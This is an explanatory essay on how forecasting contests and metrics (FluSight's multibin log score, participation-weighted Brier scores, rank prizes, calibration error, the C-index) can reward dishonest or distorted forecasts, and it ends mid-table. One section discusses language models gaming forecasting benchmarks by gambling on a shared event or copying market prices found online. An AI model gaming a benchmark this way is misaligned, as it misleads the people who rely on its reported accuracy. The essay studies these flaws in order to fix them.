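Contests that collect full probability distributions can use a proper score, but organisers often adjust it to help officials understand the result or to keep people taking part. Even a small adjustment can give forecasters an incentive to report probabilities they don't believe. Prizes can create the same incentive even when the score is not adjusted.

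### The multibin log score

Since the 2013/14 season, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have run an influenza forecasting contest called FluSight. For its first several years, teams forecast the percentage of outpatient visits due to flu-like symptoms, one to four weeks ahead. They also forecast the week the season would start, and the week and height of its peak. The organisers divided each quantity into bins, such as single weeks or steps of 0.1 percentage points, and each team gave every bin a probability.

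The CDC used the log score with one change. A forecast got credit for the probability it had put on the correct bin and also for what it had put on the neighbouring bins. If the outcome falls in bin y, and p(t) is the probability on bin t, the multibin log score is

log[p(y − d) + … + p(y) + … + p(y + d)],

where d is the number of neighbours credited on each side. Higher is better. For the 2015–16 season, McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, credited one neighbour on each side for every target. The contest later credited five for the percentages, so that anything within half a percentage point counted as accurate, and one for the weeks.

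There were sensible reasons for this. A health department doesn't care whether a forecast is off by a tenth of a point, and later corrections to the flu data can move the outcome into the next bin.

Now suppose that the season will peak in one of five weeks, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the weeks before and after have no chance. The contest credits one neighbour on each side. An honest team gets credit for 0.8 if the peak comes in the middle week, 0.7 if it comes in week two or four, and 0.3 if it comes in week one or five. With natural logarithms its expected score is

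0.4 · log 0.8 + 0.4 · log 0.7 + 0.2 · log 0.3 ≈ −0.473.

A team that puts 0.5 on week two, 0.5 on week four and nothing on week three, the most likely week, is credited with a probability of 1 if the peak comes in week three and 0.5 otherwise. Its expected score is 0.6 · log 0.5, or about −0.416, which is better than the honest team's.

| Report for weeks 1 to 5 | Expected multibin log score | Expected ordinary log score |
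| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 (honest) | −0.473 | −1.471 |
| 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | −0.416 | minus infinity |
| 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | −0.382 | minus infinity |

The last row is the best possible report. It rules out the two outer weeks, which together have a 20% chance.

*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) explains where the gain comes from. Blurring a forecast means replacing each bin's probability with the average over that bin and its d neighbours on either side. The multibin score of the original forecast equals the ordinary log score of the blurred one, plus the constant log(2d + 1). Since the ordinary log score is strictly proper, a team does best if the blurred forecast matches its beliefs as closely as possible. The contest's scoring does the blurring, so the team gains by submitting a forecast sharper than its beliefs. In the example,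 putting one third on each of the three middle weeks blurs to 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, which is close to the true probabilities.

Some of Bracher's examples are more extreme. If a team believes that the peak is equally likely to come in week 3, 4 or 5, putting 100% on week 4 scores at least as well as reporting that belief honestly, whichever of the three weeks turns out to be right. If a team gives week 2 a 60% chance and spreads the rest over the next four weeks, its best report puts about 91% on week 3 and 9% on week 5. This report moves the most likely week from 2 to 3 and gives week 4 no probability.

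The rules for the ends of the scale could make things worse. According to the CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, a forecast got credit for its probability in the first three bins if the outcome fell in the first bin, and in the last three if it fell in the last. On a five-week scale, a team could put all its probability on the middle week and get a perfect score of 0 every time. Real FluSight scales were much longer, so this mattered little.

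### Bracher's reanalysis and the reply

Bracher tested the strategy on real influenza forecasts for the whole United States in the 2016/17 season, made by a strong team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. He replaced each forecast with the version that maximised the expected multibin score if the original forecast was right. This requires only the original forecast and the value of d. He then scored both versions against what happened.

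| Target | Original forecasts | Optimised forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| 2 weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| 3 weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| 4 weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Onset week | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Peak height | −0.62 | −0.59 |

The optimised forecasts scored better on all seven targets. The one-week forecasts gained most, with the typical credited probability (the exponential of the average score) rising from about 0.74 to 0.83. The optimised one-week forecasts had separate spikes with gaps between them, and Bracher thought them unlikely to be useful to public health experts. These results come from one team in one season, so the size of the gain may not carry over, but its direction follows from the formula.

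Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose. He was more concerned that teams might do it by accident when they tuned their models to the contest's metric. At least one group avoided this. In *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018) used the ordinary log score to weight the models in their ensemble, partly because it is proper.

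In *Reply to Bracher*, Reich, Osthus and colleagues (2019) agreed with Bracher's observations about the CDC's scores but defended the scores as interpretable for public health, which their subtitle names as the goal. The exponential of the multibin score is roughly the probability that a team assigned to values within half a point of the outcome, which an official can understand. This seems a good reason to publish the number but a weak one for ranking teams by it. Bracher had likewise suggested using a proper score for evaluation and more readable measures as a supplement.

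### What the CDC used next

FluSight used the ordinary single-bin log score from the 2019/20 season onward, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply to it.

The contest also set a floor of −10 on the log score, so that a single forecast of zero couldn't ruin a team's average. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that this floor also makes the score improper. The effect is tiny, though. A team gains by reporting zero only for outcomes it gives less than about a 1 in 8,100 chance, and over 130 bins the total gain in expected score can't exceed about 0.006, compared with the 0.03 to 0.11 that the neighbour credit was worth in Bracher's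 reanalysis.

Two authors of the reply, Nicholas Reich and Evan Ray, wrote that 2021 paper together with Bracher and Tilmann Gneiting. It explains the weighted interval score, which the COVID-19 Forecast Hub adopted because its teams submitted quantiles instead of binned probabilities. Suppose a team reports a median m and K central intervals, and write IS for the interval score of each, with α equal to 1 minus that interval's target coverage. The weighted interval score for an outcome y is

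[½ · |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) · IS over the K intervals] / (K + ½).

Lower scores are better. The Hub used 11 intervals, with target coverage from 10% to 98%. The weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α in the interval score's penalty for misses, so before the final division, each unit of distance outside an interval adds 1 to the total and each unit of width adds α/2.

Suppose a team forecasts a median of 60 hospital admissions and a 50% interval from 50 to 75. If 90 people are admitted, the interval score is 25 + 4 × 15 = 85, and the weighted interval score is (15 + 0.25 × 85)/1.5, or about 24. A team that forecast 60 with certainty would score 30, its absolute error.

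The weighted interval score is proper because it is a sum of proper scores with non-negative weights. It also gives credit for near misses, as the FluSight organisers had wanted the multibin score to do. Bracher and co-authors compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31 to one with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The outcome is 190, far above both means. The wider forecast gets a slightly better log score, −9.37 against −9.69, because it gives 190 a little more probability. The closer forecast gets the better weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*).

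FluSight moved to forecasting hospital admissions. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten seasons. It scores the seasons up to 2019/20 with the exponential of the log score, and the hospital admission seasons, from 2021/22 to 2024/25, with a relative version of the weighted interval score.

### The participation-weighted Brier score

Geopolitical tournaments usually let people update their forecasts until a question closes, so the organisers must combine many daily forecasts into one score. One method that came up in the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, a four-year tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, turned out to be improper. Public platforms such as Good Judgment Open later used versions of this method.

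*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes the participation-rate weighted Brier score. A platform using this score adds up a forecaster's Brier scores for the days on which they had a forecast in place, then divides by the number of days the question was open. Often it also subtracts the crowd's score, which doesn't affect the argument.

A question can close early, which changes how much each forecast counts. One might ask whether a minister will resign this year. If the minister resigns in January, the question closes, and the forecasts from those few weeks make up the whole score. If the minister stays, the same forecasts are a small part of a year-long average. Early mistakes therefore count much more when the event happens than when it doesn't, so forecasters can improve their expected scores by exaggerating the chance that it will.

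Suppose that an event has a 60% chance of happening at the halfway point of a question, and no chance afterwards. A forecaster reports x during the first half and, if the question is still open, 0 during the second. The expected score is

0.6 · (1 − x)² + 0.4 · ½ · x².

An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.168, and reporting 75% lowers it to 0.150, the minimum possible. Sempere and Lawsen describe this as a 12% improvement, which is the difference divided by the new score; as a share of the honest score, it is 10.7%. Under the ordinary Brier score, the same exaggeration would raise the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2625.

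More generally, if the event has probability q of happening after a fraction f of the question's full length, and otherwise can't happen, the best early report is

q / [q + (1 − q) · f].

The best report approaches 1 as f shrinks. For a 10% chance that something happens at the end of the second week of a one-year question, the best report is 74%, which cuts the expected penalty from 0.081 to 0.026. For a 1% chance on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen calculate a best report of 99.86%, but they seem to have entered 1 where the formula needs 0.01. The correct figure is about 88%, still far too high for a 1% event.

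Good Judgment, the company that grew out of ACE's winning team, told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the scoring flaw and pointed it out to IARPA during the programme, but that the other participants voted not to correct it. It also says that its best forecasters were 35 to 72% more accurate than any other research team, so an unfair advantage of 10 or 20% would not have changed the winner. Sempere and Lawsen accept this. They are less sure about the effect of "extremizing", the winning team's practice of pushing the crowd's average towards 0 or 100%, because the improper score sometimes rewards it when a proper score would punish it. They guess that the effect was small.

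They also cite a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by a certain date. The crowd's probability started high and then fell, as the flawed score would encourage. But this is only one question, and the crowd could have been wrong about Thai politics.

Dividing by the question's scheduled length, even when it closes early, fixes this problem. In the 60% example, the honest and exaggerated forecasts then each get half their ordinary Brier score, so the honest one again scores better on average. Metaculus already did this in 2021. However, questions that close early are then worth fewer points, and new users complained often enough that Metaculus added an explanation to its help page.

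### Skipping questions and copying the crowd

Platforms also have to decide how to treat questions that a forecaster skips. If they rank people by their average Brier score over the questions they chose, forecasters can improve their rank by avoiding the hard ones. Someone with an average of 0.16 has an incentive to skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly, because an honest forecast there has an expected score above 0.16. Between 40% and 60%, an honest forecast makes the average worse whatever the outcome.

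Adding up relative scores has the opposite effect. A forecaster's relative score on each question is their own Brier score minus the average of everyone else's, so lower is better, and a skipped question counts as zero. Suppose two other people forecast 0.2 and 0.8. Their average Brier score is 0.34 whether or not the event happens. A newcomer who knows nothing and enters the average of their forecasts, 0.5, gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a relative score of −0.09 either way. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the crowd's average never scores worse than skipping the question.

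The copied number carries information, so the copier isn't strictly a degenerate predictor, but that information comes from other people. One of the paper's two authors, himself a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thinks a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community median with no thought, because Metaculus points also reward volume.

### Why prizes for rank reward risk

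A proper score gives forecasters who want the best expected score a reason to report what they believe. But most contests give prizes to whoever ranks highest, so a contestant who misses the prize gets nothing, whether the score was decent or terrible.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters, where the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. The first believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, her expected Brier score gets worse, but she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

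Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. The top five contestants won prizes. Landgraf told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and what his competitors would submit, then "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize".

Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to measure the incentive to distort forecasts. In one, 35 forecasters answered ten yes/no questions and competed for a place in the top five. Skilled forecasters who took their answer closest to 50% and moved it at random to 0 or 100% were the most successful group. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly came last, behind unskilled ones who got lucky. In another simulation, a forecaster who knew the true distribution for each of five numerical questions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she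 answered honestly and 17.3% when she distorted two answers. Luck evens out over more questions, and after about ten the incentive to distort a single answer was much weaker.

Prizes based on rank can also go to less accurate forecasters when everyone is honest. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 yes/no questions. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probabilities by a fixed amount, from 0 for the best contestant to 0.3 for the worst, with the direction chosen at random. The tournament scored forecasts by squared error, which is strictly proper. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the best one never won.

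If every event has a probability of exactly one half, a perfect forecaster says 0.5 each time and scores exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. With twenty such people, the chance that at least one of them beats the perfect forecaster is about 95%. The problem comes from picking the best score out of hundreds. When only two contestants are compared, the better one usually gets the better score. In Aldous's model, someone with errors of 0.10 beats someone with errors of 0.15 about three times in four.

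Aldous's result shows why gaming works, although it is not a case of an improper score, because his contestants aren't trying to game anything. A contestant who deliberately adds noise to good forecasts gains the same kind of chance at a lucky win that mediocre forecasters have by accident. The result depends heavily on the model, however. When Aldous made even the best contestants fairly inaccurate, the more accurate ones won more often. He also notes that the model treats people's errors as independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

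### Lotteries as a remedy

Paying everyone according to their score would restore the incentive to be honest, but a single large prize attracts more attention and is simpler to pay out. Witkowski and co-authors therefore looked for a way to award one prize while still encouraging honest forecasts. They proved that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. There are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth.

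Their solution is a lottery, which they call ELF. It uses a proper score R between 0 and 1, where higher is better, such as 1 minus the Brier score. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) · (own R − average R of the others).

These chances always add up to 1. A forecaster can't influence others' scores, so she can improve her chance only by improving her own expected score, and she does that best by reporting honestly. Dividing each score by the total wouldn't work, because the total depends on the outcome and would pull reports towards the less likely outcome.

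In the two-person example, with the rival reporting 0.9, the first forecaster's chance of winning, by her own estimate, is 50.5% if she honestly reports 0.8 and 48.5% if she reports 1. Honest reporting now gives her the better chance, but the prize is awarded almost at random. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no contest between two people on one event can reward honest reporting and do better at picking the more accurate forecaster.

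A second version for many events, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent and the forecasters treat them that way, honesty is still optimal, and the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of events grows, but slowly. With 100 forecasters, if the best leads the next by 0.01 in average score, it takes about a million events for the expected lead in lotteries won to match the typical random variation in one person's total. For a contest of ordinary size, asking more questions and giving prizes for total score seems more practical, though it leaves some incentive to gamble.

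### Language models on forecasting benchmarks

Asking more questions doesn't help if the answers depend on the same event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, raise this problem for benchmarks that rank language models by their forecasts. In their example, a model answers questions in September 2024 about politics and economics in 2025, and many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in between.

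Suppose that each party has a 50% chance of winning, and that every event on the benchmark has a 90% chance of happening under one party and a 10% chance under the other. The honest forecast for every event is 0.5. A model that gambles on the first party winning forecasts 0.9 instead.

| Model | Expected Brier score if the first party wins | If the other party wins | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
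| Honest: 0.5 on every question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambling: 0.9 on every question | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The gambling model is far worse on average, but over a large set of questions it beats the honest model half the time. If ten gambling models each pick a party at random, the chance that at least one picks the winner is 99.9%, so a gambling model will almost certainly top the leaderboard, whether there are a hundred questions or ten thousand.

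Paleka and colleagues suggest testing models over several separate periods, with both the forecast date and the event dates changing between periods. Otherwise the same election could affect every period. If three periods each depend on a different coin-flip event, the gambling model must guess all three correctly to beat the honest one, a one-in-eight chance. They also suggest reporting how much a model's score varies, as investors do when they compare funds.

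It is unclear whether models do this now, but human contestants have. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning and had looked for predictions that few competitors shared. Language models may not be consistent enough to carry one assumption through hundreds of questions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures how much a bettor could earn from contradictions among a model's own forecasts. One open model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 14 related questions for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day. The average profit was about 0.2% of the amount staked, roughly 40 times what rounding could explain, and it reached 1% in 6 of the 100 cases. The study also compared all 15 of its models on both this measure and the Brier score.

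This kind of check can't replace a score based on outcomes. The bettor can't profit from a model that gives every stock the same consistent set of probabilities, however uninformative those probabilities are, or from one that consistently assumes one election result.

There is also little evidence on whether stated incentives change models' predictions. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) compared predictions that three models made with and without betting incentives in a fictional market. Accuracy was 81.5% with the incentives and 79.1% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment didn't offer a prize for rank, so it didn't test whether a model would take more risk to win one. Even if no model does, a developer who tests many models and releases the one with the best score could still select one that makes risky forecasts.

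A model can also do well on forecasting benchmarks by copying the crowd. Many questions come from prediction markets, and a model that can search the web may find the current market price. ForecastBench treats the human crowd as the gold standard for open questions, and Paleka and colleagues point out that a model could match it by repeating the price it found. They propose giving every model the market price and measuring how much its forecast improves on that price, so that a model that only repeats it would score zero.

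## Calibration error and ranking scores

A good probability forecast is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the event happens. It also discriminates, meaning that it gives higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it doesn't. The Brier score and the log score each reflect both qualities in a single number. Evaluators in medicine and machine learning often want a separate number for each quality, because "off by 7 percentage points on average" is easier to explain than a Brier score of 0.135.

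Calibration error and ranking scores can each be badly misleading on their own. Calibration error doesn't measure discrimination, so a program that gives everyone the same forecast can get a perfect score. A model can also get a good ranking score with risks that are a hundred times too low, because ranking scores don't measure calibration. In some settings, the true probabilities even score worse than random guesses.

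### Expected calibration error

The best-known calibration measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, say ten bins of width 0.1, and sorts the forecasts into them. Suppose n_b of the n forecasts fall into bin b. Write p_b for their average and o_b for the share of those cases in which the event happened. Then

ECE = the sum over all bins of (n_b/n) · |p_b − o_b|.

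A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better. Suppose an illness returns in 10% of low-risk patients, who make up two thirds of the total, and in 70% of the others, so that it returns in 30% of patients overall. A program that forecasts 0.3 for everyone puts all the patients in one bin, where the average forecast and, over many patients, the observed frequency are both 0.3. Its ECE is 0. A model that distinguishes the two groups but exaggerates slightly, forecasting 0.05 and 0.8, is off by 0.05 for two thirds of patients and by 0.1 for the rest, so its ECE is 0.067.

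The program therefore has the better ECE, although its predictions don't help a doctor decide which patients to watch. The model has the better Brier score, 0.135 compared with 0.21 for the program.

Splitting the Brier score into parts shows why. Take all the cases that got the same forecast p, and let o be the share of them in which the event happened. Their average Brier score is (p − o)² + o(1 − o), by the same algebra that proves the score proper. Now average over all the forecasts, and write m for the overall rate of the event. The average of o(1 − o) equals m(1 − m) minus the average of (o − m)², so

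Brier score = average of (p − o)² − average of (o − m)² + m(1 − m).

The three terms are miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, like the parts into which Allen and colleagues split the interval score.

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True risks: 0.1 or 0.7 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Model: 0.05 or 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.135 | 0.067 |
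| Program: 0.3 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

ECE is an absolute-value version of the miscalibration column and leaves out the discrimination column. The model loses 0.005 because its predictions are too extreme and gains 0.08, sixteen times as much, because it separates the groups.

Bins can also hide miscalibration. If a model predicts 0.2 for patients whose risk is 0.4 and 0.4 for an equal number whose risk is 0.2, it ranks the two groups backwards. But if both forecasts fall in the same bin, the average forecast and the frequency are both 0.3, so the ECE is 0.

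For classifiers with many classes, evaluators usually apply ECE only to the confidence, the probability the classifier gives its top answer. With 100 equally common classes, a program that picks one at random and claims 1% confidence has an ECE of 0.

### Honest forecasts on limited data

With unlimited data, the true risks and the constant 0.3 tie on ECE, much as informative and uninformative forecasts can tie on misclassification error. But on a finite sample, the constant usually has a lower ECE than the true risks.

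With 200 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients, reporting the true risks gives an expected ECE of about 0.023, because each group's observed frequency will differ from its true risk by chance. Predicting 0.3 for everyone gives an expected ECE of about 0.017. The true risks put the two groups in separate bins, and ECE adds the sizes of their deviations. The constant prediction puts everyone in one bin, where an upward deviation in one group can cancel a downward deviation in the other.

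Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, under every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing all of a forecaster's predictions with the average of those predictions never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. For ECE without bins, where each distinct forecast is its own group, this follows from the triangle inequality, because the absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values.

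In one of their examples, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and no two cases share the same one. A forecaster who reports these probabilities therefore never makes the same prediction twice. ECE compares each prediction with the observed frequency in a single case, which is either 0 or 1, so the forecaster's ECE is at least 1/3 however much data there is. Always predicting 0.5 gives an ECE of about 0.013 on 1,000 cases. Always predicting 0.51 is miscalibrated, but it also gets a far lower ECE than reporting the true probabilities.

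Binning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that with m bins and n cases, an honest forecaster's error from chance alone is of the order of √(m/n), while that of a constant forecast, which uses one bin, is of the order of 1/√n. The choice of m can therefore change which forecaster scores better. Lu and colleagues trained a small image classifier on different portions of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, and compared the resulting versions. The relationship between confidence ECE and predictive quality reversed when they increased the number of bins from 5 to 2,000, which left an average of five of the 10,000 test photographs in each bin.

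A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast has other ways to lower calibration error besides putting every forecast in one bin. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence made of blocks of three events: a fair coin flip, then a certain 0, then a certain 1. The honest forecasts are 0.5, 0 and 1. Over many blocks, the coin is unlikely to land on 1 exactly half the time, so the 0.5 forecasts will usually look slightly miscalibrated.

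A strategic forecaster can fix this in every block. After a flip of 1, she says 0.5 again for the event she knows will be 0, and after a flip of 0, she says 0.5 for the event she knows will be 1. Exactly half of the events she gives 0.5 then turn out to be 1, so she is perfectly calibrated and her ECE is 0. Her average Brier score is twice the honest forecaster's, 0.167 against 0.083, because she hides what she knows about one event in each block.

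The problem extends beyond that one sequence. Haghtalab and colleagues also show that for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's total error on a common smoothed version of ECE grows like the square root of the number of events. A strategic forecaster can make it grow far more slowly.

Combining proper scores doesn't necessarily help either. The U-calibration error measures how much better the best fixed forecast would have done than the actual forecasts, under whichever proper score makes that gap largest. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) notes that honesty is optimal under each proper score separately but not under the worst case over all of them.

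### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Researchers call a calibration measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. This is propriety applied to a whole set of forecasts at once. A constant measure is truthful, just as a constant scoring rule is proper, so researchers add two requirements. A complete measure goes to zero for calibrated forecasts as the data grow, and a sound one does not go to zero for miscalibrated forecasts. The average Brier score is truthful but not complete, because even perfect forecasts of a fair coin score 0.25, however many flips they cover.

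Hartline and colleagues found a measure with all three properties for the case where the forecaster submits every prediction before seeing any outcome. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). For T forecasts it works like this:

1. Pick a boundary at random between 0 and 1, and split the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each group, add up forecast minus outcome over all the cases, and square the total.
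3. Add the two squares and divide by T².
4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

The usual squared version of binned ECE divides each bin's squared total by the number of cases in the bin. That division is what makes it pay to merge bins. ATB leaves it out. When outcomes are independent, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, so chance adds the same expected amount however the forecasts fall into groups. If p₁ to p_T are the true probabilities, then

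expected ATB = ATB with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes + (1/T²) · the sum of p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't influence the last term, and honest forecasts make the other term zero. Two modest changes give standard binned ECE the same property: squaring the errors instead of taking absolute values, and using bins that each hold the same number of forecasts.

For calibrated forecasts on randomly drawn cases, the expected ATB is the Brier score divided by T. On 300 patients from the earlier example, it is 0.0004 for the true risks and 0.0007 for the constant 0.3, so the true risks now score better. But the model that predicts 0.05 and 0.8 has an expected ATB of about 0.0021, three times the constant's. The constant beats this model when there are more than about 46 patients. A truthful calibration measure removes the reward for lying, but it still measures calibration, and the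 constant is better calibrated than the model.

Lu and colleagues extend this approach to problems with several classes, which creates another loophole. Suppose one of ten classes has a true probability of 0.5, another has 0.1 and the remaining eight have 0.05 each. A classifier that names the most likely class with 50% confidence has a chance variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per case. If it instead spreads its probabilities almost evenly and names the 0.1 class with 10% confidence, the variance falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Its expected error is therefore lower, although it is right only a fifth as often. Lu and colleagues close the loophole by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by the number of cases. In the example, this raises the per-case values from 0.25 to 0.75 and from 0.09 to 0.99, so the honest prediction now has the lower expected error.

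They also prove that among calibrated forecasts, a more informative one never has a larger expected truthful error. In their image experiments, the truthful errors ranked the classifiers in the same order with 5 bins and with 2,000. But they had already adjusted those classifiers to be roughly calibrated, and for calibrated forecasts a truthful error mostly reflects accuracy. The stable ordering is therefore probably closer to a ranking by accuracy than by calibration.

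### Forecasting one event at a time

ATB's guarantee depends on the forecaster committing to all the predictions in advance. For forecasts made in sequence, Haghtalab and colleagues achieved only an approximate guarantee. Their measure computes a smoothed calibration error on a random subset of the events and averages over all possible subsets. In the three-event blocks, the strategic forecaster used later forecasts to cancel earlier errors. Under this measure, she can't cancel them exactly because she doesn't know which ones will count. An honest forecaster's expected error is then at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible one, though a forecaster may still lower her expected error by misreporting.

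Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no sequential measure can be complete, sound and exactly truthful. Their simplest argument, for measures that ignore the order of events, uses n fair coin flips followed by n certain 1s. With probability 1 in 2ⁿ, every flip comes up 0. The honest record then contains n forecasts of 0.5 that were all followed by a 0, so it looks badly miscalibrated. If a forecaster instead keeps saying 0.5 through the certain 1s, half of her 0.5 forecasts are followed by a 1. Any complete and sound measure must give this second record the better score once n is large, so she gains by misreporting in this case and loses nothing otherwise.

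Gokul and colleagues construct a measure that keeps any gain from such a rare event tiny. They take a smoothed calibration error, subtract an allowance for chance, set any negative result to zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. Under this measure, the expected error of honest forecasts is within a factor of the best possible, and that factor approaches 1 almost exponentially fast.

The drawback of the allowance is that it hides small calibration errors. The allowance and the weight on the Brier score can both be set to 1 divided by the fourth root of the number of forecasts. For 10,000 forecasts that is 0.1, so the measure ignores any smoothed calibration error up to 0.1. In the patient example, the 0.05-and-0.8 model has a smoothed error of only about 0.025. At that sample size, the calibration part of the measure would be zero for both the model and the constant, and the model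 would score better on the Brier part alone.

### The concordance index

Doctors often need to know who is at greater risk, and they use ranking scores for this. The most common one for survival data (data on the time until an event such as death) is the concordance index, or C-index.

Survival data are incomplete when studies end or patients leave before the event. If a patient is alive at the last contact, the record shows only that death came later, and statisticians call it censored. The C-index therefore uses only pairs of patients for which the data show who had the event first. It is the share of those pairs in which that patient had the higher predicted risk, with ties counting as half. A perfect ordering scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

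Suppose Anna dies after two years, Ben leaves the study after three, Carla dies after five, and David is still alive when the study ends after six. Four pairs are usable, because Anna died before the other three and Carla died before David. The other two pairs can't be used, because nobody knows whether Ben outlived Carla or David. If a model gives Anna, Ben, Carla and David risks of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, it ranks Anna's three pairs correctly and Carla and David incorrectly, so its C-index is 0.75, and it would still be 0.75 if all four risks were divided by 100.

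For a yes/no outcome, the same calculation compares every case in which the event happened with every case in which it did not, and the result equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure in machine learning. Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2022), in *Methodological concerns about "concordance-statistic for benefit" as a measure of discrimination*, note that AUC is proper as long as there is no censoring. The true risks get the best expected score, but so do any other forecasts that rank the cases in the same order. In the earlier patient example, the true risks of 0.1 and 0.7 have an AUC of 0.82, as do forecasts of 0.05 and 0.8 and forecasts of 0.001 and 0.002. The constant forecast of 0.3, which had a perfect ECE, has an AUC of 0.5.

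### Risk by a fixed date

Many medical models predict the risk of an event by a certain date, such as death within one year, and researchers often judge them by the C-index. A model that predicts the true risks can get a worse C-index than one that doesn't. Paul Blanche and co-authors reported this result in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks* (2019). Xia and colleagues cite that paper, as does *Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures* (Sonabend, Bender and Vollmer, 2022).

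A made-up example shows how this can happen. Half of a group of patients have a dangerous operation. Their true risk of dying within a year is 0.10, and those who survive the year live for decades. The other half take a drug. Their true one-year risk is 0.05, but those who survive the year die over the next five years.

If researchers follow everyone until death, the C-index compares the model's one-year risks with the order of deaths over the patients' whole lives. In a pair with one patient from each group, the drug patient dies first about 90% of the time. A model that reports the true one-year risks therefore gets a C-index of 0.30, while one that swaps the two risks gets 0.70 and one that gives everyone the same number gets 0.5.

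The score also depends on how long the study lasts. If researchers stop following these patients after one year, only deaths in that year create usable pairs, and the true risks score about 0.59. *Comparing predictions among competing risks models with rare events* notes that Harrell's C-index, the version described above, depends on the pattern of censoring. In this example, that pattern determines whether the true risks score better than random guessing.

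A time-dependent AUC is a better choice for a fixed date. It compares patients who had the event by that date with patients who did not, so the outcome is yes/no again. The true one-year risks then score 0.59 even when researchers follow everyone until death.

### C-hacking

The C-index has several versions, and researchers can apply each in more than one way. Sonabend and colleagues use "C-hacking" for the unfair comparisons this allows, whether deliberate or accidental. Examples are reporting only the version that favours one's own model, or calling different versions by the same name.

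The problem is worst for models that predict a whole survival curve, which gives the chance of surviving past each point in time. A Cox model, the standard statistical method, directly gives each patient a single relative risk, but a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, gives a curve. To rank patients with most versions of the C-index, researchers have to reduce each curve to one number, and papers often don't report how.

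Sonabend and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to two thirds of a data set on 300 rats and tested them on the rest.

| How the curves were compared | Cox model | Random survival forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
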